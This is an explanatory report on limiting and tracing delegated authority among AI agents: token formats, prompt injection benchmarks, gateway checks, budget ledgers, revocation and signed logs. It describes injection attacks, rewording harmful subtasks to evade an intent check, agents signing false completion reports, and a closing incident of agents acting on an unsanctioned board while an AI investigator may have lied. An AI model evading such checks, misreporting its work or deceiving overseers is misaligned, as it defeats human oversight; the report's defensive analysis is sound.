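A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, or HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the tag. The payment service has a secret key K and gives each macaroon an identifier. Each restriction, called a caveat, produces a new tag, and the previous tag serves as the key:

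```
t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)
```

The user's token has one caveat, "amount at most $500", and the tag t₁. The office agent narrows the token by adding a second caveat, "amount at most $300, supplier Acme Paper", and computing its tag, t₂, with t₁ as the key. It sends the invoice agent the identifier, both caveats and t₂, but not t₁. The payment service starts from K, recomputes the tags in order and compares the last one with t₂. If the invoice agent deletes the second caveat, it needs t₁ to make the token valid again, and it cannot compute t₁ from t₂.

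Macaroons do not need an ordering of scopes or the difficult comparisons between parent and child, because the service requires every request to satisfy every caveat. If the invoice agent adds "amount at most $350" to a token already limited to $300, the token remains valid but the limit stays at $300. However, caveats can take any form, and the service has to understand each one. Niyikiza's more rigid format lets anyone with the chain confirm that each step narrowed the permission before trying to use it.

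The secret key, K, is a larger problem for agents. A service needs K to verify a macaroon, and with K it can also create new ones. Asor rejects macaroons for this reason. If ten companies could check the user's tokens, each could forge them. A service without the key could ask another party that has it, but verification would then require a call to a server again.

Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block of permissions, which includes a fresh public key, and sends the matching private key along with the token. The office agent uses that private key to sign a second block containing its restrictions and another fresh public key. It then passes on the new private key but not the old one. The payment service verifies the first block with the issuer's public key and each later block with the public key in the block before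 it, so it can check tokens without being able to create them. The invoice agent cannot remove the second block because it lacks the earlier private key.

Biscuit expresses its rules in a form of Datalog, a logic programming language, so every service needs software that can evaluate them. Like macaroons, Biscuit tokens usually work for whoever holds them, which is a weakness when agents pass tokens through messages, logs and model inputs that others can read.

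### How a service walks the chain in the 2026 drafts

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens and Asor's Agent Delegation Chain both use JSON Web Tokens, the signed format that many OAuth systems already use. Both also tie every token to its holder's private key.

To derive the invoice agent's token in Niyikiza's format, the office agent writes the narrower limits and includes the invoice agent's public key. It adds a fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) of its own token and signs the result with its own private key. When the invoice agent wants to pay Acme, it sends the payment service the complete chain and a freshly signed proof that states the tool and the exact arguments. The service then works from the first token to the last:

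1. It verifies the first token with the issuer's public key, which it already trusts.
2. It verifies the second token with the office agent's public key, which it finds in the first. Only the office agent can have signed the second token.
3. It confirms that the depth has gone up by exactly one and is within the limit, that the expiry is no later, that no tool or argument limit is wider, and that the fingerprint matches the first token.
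4. It repeats the second and third steps for any further tokens.
5. It compares the requested payment with the limits in the last token.
6. It verifies that the last token's holder signed the proof within about 30 seconds of the request, and for this exact payment.

If any check fails, the service refuses the payment. It also refuses if it finds a type of limit it does not recognise, because ignoring that limit would widen the permission.

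The fingerprint prevents a form of splicing. The office agent might hold two grants, one for stationery and one for an event, that both permit payments to Acme. Without the fingerprint, someone could present the invoice agent's token as part of the event grant. The amount would still be within the limits, but the payment would appear under the wrong task and might still go through if the right one were cancelled.

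The service can perform these checks without contacting the issuer. However, someone who copied a proof could submit it again within the time window and trigger a second payment. Niyikiza therefore requires services to remember which proofs they have accepted for actions with side effects. A payment company with several servers needs all of them to share this record.

Asor's verifier performs similar checks in eight steps. The draft requires a valid signature on every token and specifies the key that must verify the first, but it does not specify whose key must verify the others. A developer would have to infer that the parent's holder signs the child, as in Niyikiza's draft. If a service accepted any valid signature, someone who had only copied the office agent's token could write a child token tied to their own key.

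Neither draft fully restores the user's identity. Niyikiza leaves out the field for the user's name because an agent could fill it in with any value. The chain therefore links keys, and each deployment must determine which people or companies own them. Asor's tokens include the usual subject field, but the verification steps do not check that it stays the same from hop to hop. A system that needs both limits and names would have to combine these tokens with something like an "act" claim.

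Sending the whole chain also lets the recipient read the limits in earlier tokens, because the tokens are signed but not encrypted. If the invoice agent presented its chain to a supplier's agent, the supplier would learn that the user had been willing to pay up to $500.

A chain of two or more tokens may also be too large for a request's headers and have to go in the body instead. Niyikiza estimates that one token takes up 1 to 4 kilobytes, while common web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes carrying a similar chain in a header, where it could exceed this limit unless its links are smaller.

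All these documents are individual drafts, not standards. Niyikiza posted the first version of the Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft in March 2026 and the second on 15 June. In October, the Internet Engineering Task Force's document tracker still showed the second version as the latest and listed no working group for it. The draft will expire on 17 December unless renewed. Asor posted the first version of a separate draft in August and the second in September. That draft expires on 7 March 2027, and Asor intends its design to converge with Niyikiza's. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, and reports that the OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its charter in June.

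### The objection that parent tokens stay valid

On 15 June 2026, Niyikiza announced the new version on the OAuth working group's mailing list and asked for reviews. Neil Madden (2026), a self-described fan of macaroons, asked why the draft did not use them. He pointed out that an agent narrowing a macaroon removes the previous tag, so the recipient cannot recover the wider permission. In Niyikiza's design, by contrast, the invoice agent receives the office agent's token as part of the chain, and that token remains valid. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from replaying the first token or any other parent token.

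Niyikiza replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an office agent may need to issue several narrow tokens to different agents while continuing to make payments itself. The invoice agent can't replay the office agent's token because the payment service requires a proof made with the office agent's private key, and the invoice agent has only a copy of the token. Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks macaroons' protection against going back to a broader token, and that anyone who steals a holder's key can use that holder's token until it expires or someone revokes it.

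If a service follows the draft, the invoice agent cannot replay the copied token to make a payment. It also cannot derive a new $500 token from the copy, because the service verifies each child token with the parent holder's key. This protection fails if the service skips the proof or if two agents share a key. Niyikiza's draft assumes that agents never share keys across a delegation, but it leaves developers to decide how to store and replace keys.

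| | Macaroons | Biscuit | Niyikiza's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a service needs to verify a token | The issuer's secret key | The issuer's public key | The issuer's public key |
| What a thief needs to use a copied token | Nothing more | Usually nothing more | The holder's private key |
| What a recipient needs to undo the last narrowing | The previous tag | The previous private key | The parent holder's private key |

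The two approaches therefore protect against different mistakes. Anyone who copies a macaroon from a log can use it, but using Niyikiza's token also requires the key. However, an agent that passes on a narrowed macaroon never gives the recipient a complete copy of the wider token, so later theft of the sender's signing key is not a concern. Tying tokens to a key seems the better choice for messages between companies, because those tokens may pass through many logs and model inputs.

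Niyikiza promised to add the comparison with macaroons to the draft's security section and to state more clearly that intermediate tokens are tied to their holders. Neither change had appeared in a new version by October. Asor's draft, which came out after the exchange, does have a section on parent tokens that remain valid. It tells developers to combine short lifetimes, proof of the holder's key, fingerprints and early revocation.

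### What AgentCap measured

AgentCap combines the two routes. A central policy engine issues the first token, and an agent can then sign a narrower one for another agent in the same session. A gateway in front of the tools checks each call. It checks a delegated chain from the last token back to the first, the opposite order from Niyikiza's verifier, and finishes by verifying the first token against the policy engine's key.

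Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed these operations over 10,000 repetitions and found medians of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one, and 151.4 for a three-level delegation chain. These times are too short to include a call to a server in another company's data centre. The cryptography therefore adds little delay, and the choice between a central server and offline narrowing depends more on network delays, reliability and the ability to cancel tokens quickly.

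In controlled scenarios, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. The team designed these attempts, so the result shows that the software enforced its rules in the cases they thought of. It does not measure how well the system would resist an attacker looking for bugs.

The team also ran AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests, with and without AgentCap.

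| Test set and model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Delegation accounts for little of these large reductions. AgentCap also checks the declared purpose of each call and the source of sensitive arguments. For example, the policy engine refuses to issue a token if a payment's recipient appears only in an untrusted document. The team wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and finalized them before the tests. A company would have to do similar work for its own tools. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences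 may be due to chance.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy did not mark an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Even when there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, partly because it refused calls that lacked a required earlier step.

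The offline drafts have less evidence to support them. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, a company that has built a reference implementation of the format. Niyikiza reports that an automated search of the format's narrowing rules, with up to eight limits and eight values, found no counterexample. That search covers only part of the rules, and the formal verification is unfinished. Neither Niyikiza nor Asor reports a trial with agents run by different companies, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list secure delegation between independently run agents as future work.

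## What narrow permissions leave open: combinations, budgets, intent and revocation

A service that verifies a narrowed token checks one delegation chain and one request. It can confirm that no agent passed on more authority than it held, but the token doesn't show what the agents did earlier, how much other agents have spent from the same grant, whether the request serves the user's purpose, or whether the user has since withdrawn permission. Agents can therefore do harm even when every token is valid. The proposed remedies all rely on information kept outside the token.

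### Two allowed actions and a forbidden result

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read confidential contracts, so that it can answer employees' questions about them, and to send email. An attacker plants an instruction to read a contract and email it to an outsider. The agent's permissions allow both actions, and it needs both for its ordinary work. A token could limit whom the agent can email, but only if someone can list the recipients in advance.

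Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes forbidden combinations part of the permission. A scope has four components: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session (X). When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

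```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

The first three components can only shrink along the chain, while the list of forbidden pairs can only grow.

A gateway between the agents and their tools enforces these limits. It sorts each tool call into an action type, such as "read" or "send externally", and keeps a session history that the agents cannot edit. If the history contains "read" and the list pairs it with "send externally", the gateway refuses the email. An agent might get around this rule by reading a contract, writing its contents to a new file and sending that file to an internal address, since none of those pairs is on the list. To prevent this, the gateway can also refuse ordered sequences of three or more types, even if other actions come in between.

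Some legitimate tasks, such as sending a contract to a client, require a forbidden pair. The person who starts the session can exempt the pair in advance, but then the gateway no longer blocks it for an attacker either.

Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, no series of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Each forbidden outcome must require at least one pair of action types, and the list of forbidden pairs must include such a pair for every outcome. The list must stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must decide on one action at a time. Otherwise, two agents could submit the two halves of a forbidden pair together, and both could pass because neither was in the history yet. The proof is that the gateway would have refused whichever action in the pair came second. The hard part is writing a complete list, because the people who write it can only cover the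 outcomes they have thought of.

The first test replayed 1,054 cases from InjecAgent without running a language model. In each case, the agent had already made a legitimate call and was about to make the attacker's.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No gateway | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

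Removing a single pair from the list let through two-fifths of the thefts. Direct harm remained common even with the complete list because many of those attacks need only one permitted action with a harmful detail that the gateway does not check, such as the wrong recipient for a payment.

In a second test, Muruaga ran live agents on AgentDojo tasks and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model would resist. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate for sending data or money out fell from 75–100% to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar events. The last two reductions came mainly from a separate check against the task's declared purpose.

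The gateway starts a new history for each session, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga tested this, and the gateway did not block it. The design assumes a single company's policy system, and delegation between companies could create a similar gap. If one company's gateway recorded the reading and another's recorded the sending, neither would have a record of both unless they shared their histories.

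### Two $300 tokens from one $500 grant

Suppose the user's $500 grant is a limit on total spending. The office agent gives a $300 token to an invoice agent and another to a travel agent. Each token is narrower than the grant and passes every check, but together the two agents can spend $600.

Offline narrowing cannot prevent this, because neither chain contains information about the other. Writing "total: $500" into both tokens would not help, because each service would still have no record of payments made elsewhere. As Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, narrowing a permission does not use it up. Two agents can hold the same permission, but only one of them should be able to spend the last dollar. They cite earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems.

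Handing out shares that add up to no more than $500 is safer, but the agents can still overspend if a message is lost. Suppose the invoice agent receives $300 and the travel agent receives $200, which it spends. The invoice agent sends a $300 payment, and the reply is lost. After a timeout, the controlling software treats the payment as failed and refunds the $300 to the office agent, which passes it to the travel agent. The travel agent spends it, and then the original payment goes through. The agents have now spent $800, although every allocation added up correctly.

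A longer timeout would not solve the problem, because while the controller waits, a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang treat the budget as credits that only one agent can own at a time. Delegating a credit removes it from the sender, and each payment follows four steps:

1. The agent's ledger reserves the most the payment could cost and saves this record to disk.
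2. The ledger marks the amount as being in doubt and signs a permit for that exact payment. Only then may the request go out.
3. A gateway in front of the payment service verifies the permit. It accepts each payment identifier only once, so if the agent repeats the request, it gets the earlier result back and makes no second payment.
4. When a signed receipt arrives, the ledger records the actual charge as spent and releases the rest.

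The table shows how the ledger would handle the lost reply, before the travel agent spends anything. The total is $500 in every row.

| Event | Available | Reserved | In doubt | Spent | Written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent prepares the payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The request may have gone out | $200 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $0 |
| The timeout passes | $200 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $0 |
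| Either: a receipt arrives for $280 | $220 | $0 | $0 | $280 | $0 |
| Or: the gateway proves that no payment happened | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Or: nobody can establish the outcome | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300 |

A sixth category covers credit in transit between two agents, when neither can spend it.

If the payment service does not respond, the payment may still have happened. To rule it out, the gateway must certify that it never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives later. Without that certificate or a receipt, the $300 stays in doubt until an administrator writes it off. The user may be unable to use money that nobody spent, but the agents cannot exceed the grant.

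Exclusive credits also let agents keep working when they lose contact with one another. Suppose two agents share the last $100 and the network between them fails. If each is allowed to spend whenever it receives a request, both could spend the same $100, since neither can see what the other has spent. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this while keeping shared money available on both sides. Someone has to assign the money before the failure. An agent can then spend its own credit without contacting the issuer, but once that credit runs out, the agent has to wait, even if another agent has credit to spare.

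Zhou and Zhang point out that language models complicate retries. After a timeout, ordinary software repeats the same request with the same identifier, but an agent may split the payment or switch to another tool. The service may then treat the second attempt as new. Under the credit system, that attempt can only use credit that is still available, so total spending stays within $500, but the user could pay part of the same invoice twice.

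The evidence for the method comes from mathematical proofs and small tests. An exhaustive search of a model with two units of budget and two agents covered 16,592 states and found no violation. Zhu and Wang also built a prototype and ran it through ten scenarios, killing its processes nine times at critical moments. A separate checker found no overspending, and it detected the error in a version that deliberately refunded money after a timeout. The prototype tests did not cover transfers between separate databases, which delegation between companies would probably need, or the merging of credits from several agents. The tests involved no language model or real payment provider.

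The guarantee also requires that agents have no other route to the payment service, and that the service enforce the maximum charge and issue accurate receipts. If the only evidence of a charge is an agent's own report, the ledger can balance even when the real bill is higher than the recorded amount.

### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

An agent at a benefits office may need to query applicants' records to check their eligibility. It could use the same query to build demographic profiles that nobody asked for. The token permits the query in both cases.

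Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes comparing every delegated subtask with the user's original goal. In this design, intended for US federal agencies, a central service must approve and sign each hand-over. The drift checks that Unit 42 proposed apply to messages during a session, but this check runs before the next agent receives its token. It has three layers:

1. A filter rejects descriptions that contain listed words, such as "exfiltrate".
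2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal. Its input states that the agent may perform only tasks that support the goal, then describes what the agent is about to do.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, a fixed rule can overrule it. This happens when the description contains an ordinary work verb, such as "verify" or "generate", and none of the listed words.

The third layer exists because the model often misclassifies a legitimate change of topic as a contradiction. But the rule also weakens the check, since an attacker can phrase a harmful subtask in ordinary office language so that the rule overrides the model's classification.

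The share of harmful subtasks that the check caught varied widely:

| Test of the intent check alone | Caught |
|---|---|
| Untrained model on government delegation text | 1.7% |
| Model trained on 190 examples | 88.3% |
| Check with the untrained model on the 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark | 13.3% |
| Sophisticated rewordings of harmful subtasks | 13% |

The 88.3% comes from cross-validation, in which the model trains on four-fifths of the 190 examples and is scored on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. Patil also lists 88.3% as the trained model's result on the benchmark, but it appears to be carried over from the cross-validation, because no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. The trained model also wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless subtasks before the overruling rule was applied.

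The complete system stopped all 150 attacks in the benchmark and raised no false alarms in 366 harmless scenarios. But it achieved the same result without the intent check, using only lists of permitted calls to other software and permitted output types. The intent check helped by stopping 20 attacks earlier, before the agent received a token. Patil acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the defences could catch it.

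The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the intent check catches misuse the lists would miss, which is the main reason to have the check. In the benefits example, the output list could block a result labelled as a demographic profile but could not detect biased reasoning in a result labelled as an eligibility decision. An attack that uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of output and has an innocent description would pass all the checks.

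A better model would not fully solve this, because the description may not contain the information needed to judge it. One of Patil's examples is "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean community support or selling personal data to insurers. The word filter flagged none of eight such ambiguous descriptions, and the trained model classified six as neutral.

Muruaga has the person who starts the session declare its purpose as a set of permitted actions and resources. Ordinary software then compares each call with that set, without judging descriptions. Rewording an instruction cannot change the comparison, but the categories are coarse. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in the AgentDojo test, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. Most of these created calendar events during tasks that also required the agent to write something. The comparison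 could not distinguish events the user wanted from events the attacker wanted.

### Withdrawing a permission after delegation

Suppose the user cancels the $500 grant at 10:18. The invoice agent has a token that expires at 10:30, and it has given a transfer agent one that expires at 10:25. Both agents have copies of signed data that the user cannot delete. A service will keep accepting each token until it expires unless the service detects the cancellation.

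If only expiry can stop the invoice agent, it could keep spending for another 12 minutes. A two-minute token would reduce the risk, but the agent would have to renew it constantly. If only a server can renew tokens, the agent would lose much of the independence that offline narrowing was meant to provide.

Alternatively, the issuer can publish a status list, a signed file showing which tokens it has cancelled. Services download the list at intervals, so a cancelled token keeps working until they next download it. If a service checks every token in the chain, cancelling the user's grant also invalidates all the tokens derived from it. Cancelling only the invoice agent's token is harder, because the office agent created it offline and the issuer may have no record of it. The office agent would have to report the token to the issuer or publish its own status list.

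Cascading revocation uses a central record of the whole chain. Patil's service issues every token, so it can mark one as revoked together with all its descendants. How quickly this takes effect depends on the risk of the tool:

- For high-risk actions, such as deleting records or sending data outside, the agent needs the service's approval before every call. Once the service has revoked the token, it refuses the next call.
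- For medium-risk actions, such as reading personal data, the agent checks for revocations at regular intervals and may continue until the next check.
- For low-risk actions, such as reading public data, an audit finds any misuse afterwards.

In Patil's measurement, revoking a chain of two tokens took 0.009 milliseconds. This figure cannot include the time a revocation would take to reach agents over a network, which is likely to matter more.

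Revoking every descendant can also stop legitimate work. The transfer agent might be working for both the invoice agent and a payroll agent. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, revokes individual links between agents instead. If the user cancels the link through the invoice agent, the transfer agent keeps its access as long as the payroll link or another independent link remains valid.

None of these methods undoes work that has already left the agent. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a revocation depends on how far the work has progressed.

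| Situation when the user cancels | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the request | Block it |
| A service has received the request | Nothing, unless the service can cancel it |
| The reply was lost and the outcome is unknown | Block a retry, but not show whether the first attempt worked |
| The agent has already read the data | Block further reading, but not remove the copies |
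| A recipient already has the information | Nothing |

In Zhu and Wang's design, the payment gateway responds to a revocation by rejecting old requests it has not yet accepted, but payments it has already accepted may still finish. The money for those payments still counts as in doubt or spent, so nobody can use it again. Their prototype handled this correctly when it accepted a payment before the revocation and completed it afterwards.

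### Delay, central dependence and failed tasks

The checks are fast. Muruaga's gateway completed 99% of its decisions within 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop. In Patil's system, each step took about 20 milliseconds, including 15 for the language model. Requests to Zhu and Wang's prototype typically took 10 to 12 milliseconds, including the time to start the database program. All of these measurements come from local machines, so they exclude network delays between companies.

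Patil estimates that 10,000 steps an hour would require about 56 hours of processor time a day. This appears to be an arithmetic error, since 240,000 steps a day at 20 milliseconds each would take about 1.3 hours.

Dependence on shared infrastructure is a greater drawback. Patil acknowledges that an attacker who compromised the central service would defeat all its guarantees. Requiring signatures from two of three servers reduces this risk. In a simulation, the system kept working when one server crashed or produced false signatures, but stopped issuing tokens when two crashed. Muruaga's gateway also blocks every action if it cannot reach the store where it records evidence. Blocking is the safer response, but an outage of the security system then stops the agents too. Zhu and Wang need less central contact because agents can spend credit they already hold, although every payment must still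 pass through a gateway that the agents cannot bypass.

The checks also cause legitimate tasks to fail. Muruaga measured this on 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when simulated approval was available. With simulated approval, the completion rate did not fall for travel tasks, but it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% for banking tasks. The simulation did not measure how long a real person would take to decide or how often they would approve something harmful.

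## Making messages between agents readable and traceable

Checks on purpose, budgets and combined actions depend on records of what agents did and told one another, as does any investigation after something has gone wrong. "Transparent communication" is too vague to build or audit, but it can be broken into five requirements that an auditor can test.

| A person must be able to | How to test it | What meets it |
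|---|---|---|
| See the messages | Pick a message at random from an agent's log and look for it on the user's screen | An activity display |
| Understand them | Ask a reader what the recipient will do next and what data it will receive | Plain language |
| Tell who sent each one | Change the sender's name in a stored message and see whether the check fails | A signature on the message |
| Know that none are missing | Delete one message from the middle of the log and one from the end, and see whether the check detects both | A hash-linked log whose latest hash someone else holds |
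| Link each to a permission | Start from an action and work back to what the user approved | Trace and delegation identifiers |

### What each requirement takes

Because users do not normally see smuggled turns, Unit 42 recommends that applications show them the client agent's live activity, its tool calls, or a visual sign that a remote agent has sent instructions. The display should show the original message rather than a summary, which the message could influence. It covers only messages that pass through the client. The traveller's app can show what the planning agent and the routing agent write to each other, but the routing agent's messages to the traffic agent stay on other companies' servers.

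A message in plain English can still be unclear. A reader who sees "Apply earlier limits, same context" but has not seen the earlier limits cannot tell what the recipient may do. Repeating the limits makes the message longer but easier to check. Structured data must be translated into readable text, and ordinary software can do this with fixed templates, so a model cannot distort it.

Identifying a message's sender is hard because A2A's login credentials travel outside the message. Once the web request is over, the recipient may have only unsigned text, which it could edit. If the sender signs the text together with the recipient's name and the time, anyone with the sender's public key can detect a later change. Some servers do not check who is calling. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. Logs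 on such servers cannot reliably identify the immediate caller.

A hash-linked log makes deletions detectable. The software computes a fingerprint of each record together with the previous fingerprint:

```
hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)
```

The sign ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes or removes record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But whoever runs the log can recompute the whole sequence, so another party needs a copy of a recent fingerprint. Without that copy, the operator could also cut off the last ten records and leave a shorter log that passes every check.

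An agent can also leave a message out of its log from the start. Comparing the sender's log with the recipient's reveals the omission if only one of them left the message out, but not if both did or if they used a channel that nobody was logging.

A trace identifier is a random label that the first agent creates and every later agent copies into its messages. The context identifier cannot replace it in systems such as MuleSoft's, where each hop has its own context identifier. A delegation identifier points to the token under which an agent sent the message. Anyone who has seen a trace identifier can copy it, so it is weaker evidence than a delegation identifier, whose token has a signature and limits that an investigator can check.

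These parts exist separately, but Sweeney finds no standard for a portable audit trail that records which agent used whose credential, for what operation, when, and through which chain. The signed receipts in Sweeney's draft fill this gap only among agents that use the same delegation server. Companies with different servers would still have to agree on a common record.

### One record from a three-agent task

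In the traveller's task, the agents may read only Thursday's calendar entries. The planning agent (A) passes the task to the routing agent (B) with that condition. B then writes to the traffic agent (C), and B's log stores this record:

```json
{
  "sequence": 18,
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:14:05Z",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3a",
  "context_id": "context-52",
  "from": "routing-agent-B",
  "to": "traffic-agent-C",
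  "text": "Find a clear time to drive to the airport. Check the traveller's calendar.",
  "delegation_id": "grant-B-to-C",
  "parent_delegation_id": "grant-A-to-B",
  "previous_hash": "sha256:91c4...",
  "signature": "5e07..."
}
```

Record 18 looks harmless on its own. But an investigator who searches the companies' logs for "trace-7f3a" finds A's earlier message to B, which includes the words "Thursday's entries only". B's message doesn't include those words, so B dropped the condition.

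The investigator uses the delegation identifiers to check what each agent was allowed to do, starting with the limits in the token called "grant-B-to-C". If the token covered only Thursday, the calendar service should have refused any other day, regardless of what B wrote. If it covered the whole calendar, the service had no reason to refuse, and the investigator checks "grant-A-to-B" to find out whether B widened the permission or A had already granted too much.

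The sequence number and the previous hash tie the record to the one before it. B's signature covers all the other fields, so if B later alters its record, C can show this with its own signed copy. C's log should contain a matching record of receipt, because without it B can show that it signed a message but not that C received it.

### What a signed log proves

With both records, an investigator can establish that someone holding B's key sent this text to C. But a signed message can still be wrong or invented. If C replies that the roads will be clear at ten, its signature shows only that someone holding C's key sent that reply.

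Nor does the signature show that B was working properly, because a compromised agent still signs with its genuine key.

The signer also writes the time, so someone who steals a key could sign a new message with an old date. Hash links make this harder because a backdated record has to go between existing ones, which changes every later fingerprint. The forgery is detectable as long as another party stored one of the original versions of those fingerprints before the theft.

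A log may also name the wrong model. Sweeney's protocol has an optional field for the model behind an agent, but the agent fills it in, and the agent's credential stays valid if the operator substitutes another model. Proving which model was running would require evidence from the computer that ran it, and the draft leaves that to other work.

Sweeney recommends that an agent create a new key pair for each session, which limits the damage from a stolen key. But this adds another step for investigators, who have to establish which company controlled each key, and the field that names the operator is optional too.

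### Completion records

A message log shows what agents asked for, but not necessarily what they did. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which uses Biscuit tokens for delegation chains, stores information about their actions in the token. When the work is finished, the last agent may add one more signed block, called a completion block, with a status, a hash of the result, the cost and the amount of model text processed.

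In Prakash's example, an orchestrator has a budget of $5.00 and authorises a research agent to spend $0.50. The research agent gives a temporary agent $0.10 and permission only to search. The temporary agent reports in its completion block that it finished the job for $0.03, using 1,200 tokens (here, the units of text a model processes). The chain then records who authorised the work, which agents passed it on, what limits applied at each step, what the outcome was and whether anyone checked it.

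AIP has three levels of trust for that outcome:

- By default, the agent that did the work reports its own result.
- The agent that delegated the work can verify the result independently and add its own signed block.
- An outside party, such as an audit service or a human reviewer, can sign a block instead.

Like any signed log, the default level can't show that the agent's work is any good. The result hash only lets someone confirm that a document is the one the agent reported. The hash in Prakash's example begins with e3b0c4, as the SHA-256 hash of an empty file does. It is presumably a placeholder, but an agent could sign a record that reports a completed task when it has delivered nothing.

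The value of the second signature depends on the task. A payment is easy to confirm with the bank, but confirming a contract review means rereading the contract, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the review. Using an outside verifier avoids the need to rely on either agent, but the verifier has to see the result, which may be confidential.

An honest agent can also file a false report. If the reply to a payment request is lost, as in the case Zhu and Wang describe, the agent may record the payment as failed even though it later goes through. Completion records therefore need an "outcome unknown" status that can be corrected later.

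Completion blocks are also optional, so a missing one may mean that the work failed, that the agent is still working, or that it withheld its report. The last agent can sign two different blocks and give each to a different reader, because it still holds the key for adding to the chain. The readers would notice only by comparing copies.

Prakash tested AIP with six attacks, running each 100 times. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six, and a system with no authentication stopped none.

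| Attack | Ordinary signed token | AIP |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than allowed | Accepted | Rejected |
| Reusing an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without a stated purpose | Accepted | Rejected |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

The 600 attempts amount to little more than six tests, because the software applies the same fixed rules each time. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary tokens do not have. None of the six tests involved a false completion record, so the perfect score does not measure how reliable these records are.

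The most important AIP rule for readability is that every delegation must include a short explanation of its purpose, such as "research query: climate policy trends". A service must reject a token whose explanation is empty. Software can check that the field contains text, but not that the text is honest or useful, so an explanation as vague as "task for user" would pass.

AIP adds little delay. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a job of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086% of the total. That figure covers creating, delegating and verifying tokens. Prakash does not give a separate time for writing a completion block. Having a second party check the work would take far longer.

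### Too many messages for people to read

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* takes these figures from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote the report with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

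One person spending 30 seconds on each of 70,000 messages would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all. A team of three would need almost five weeks, without following up anything suspicious. Files would take longer, and a reader might not understand all the messages. METR's David Rein, who did not work on the report, wrote that the agents had developed their own dialect, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

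The investigators therefore relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found AI agents unreliable at this kind of investigation but called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying about what it had read, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the current models, but he thinks this will probably change.

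Mistakes and deception call for different precautions. If an automated reader must cite a record number for every claim, a person can check the cited records and catch invented or misread evidence, but not omissions. A second model from another developer might find some of the omissions, and would be less likely to share a motive for hiding them.

Judging agents can be inconsistent even without deception. Han's judging agent classified every attack run twice, and its two classifications differed for more than a tenth of the runs. At the same rate, people would have to decide about 7,300 of every 70,000 messages.

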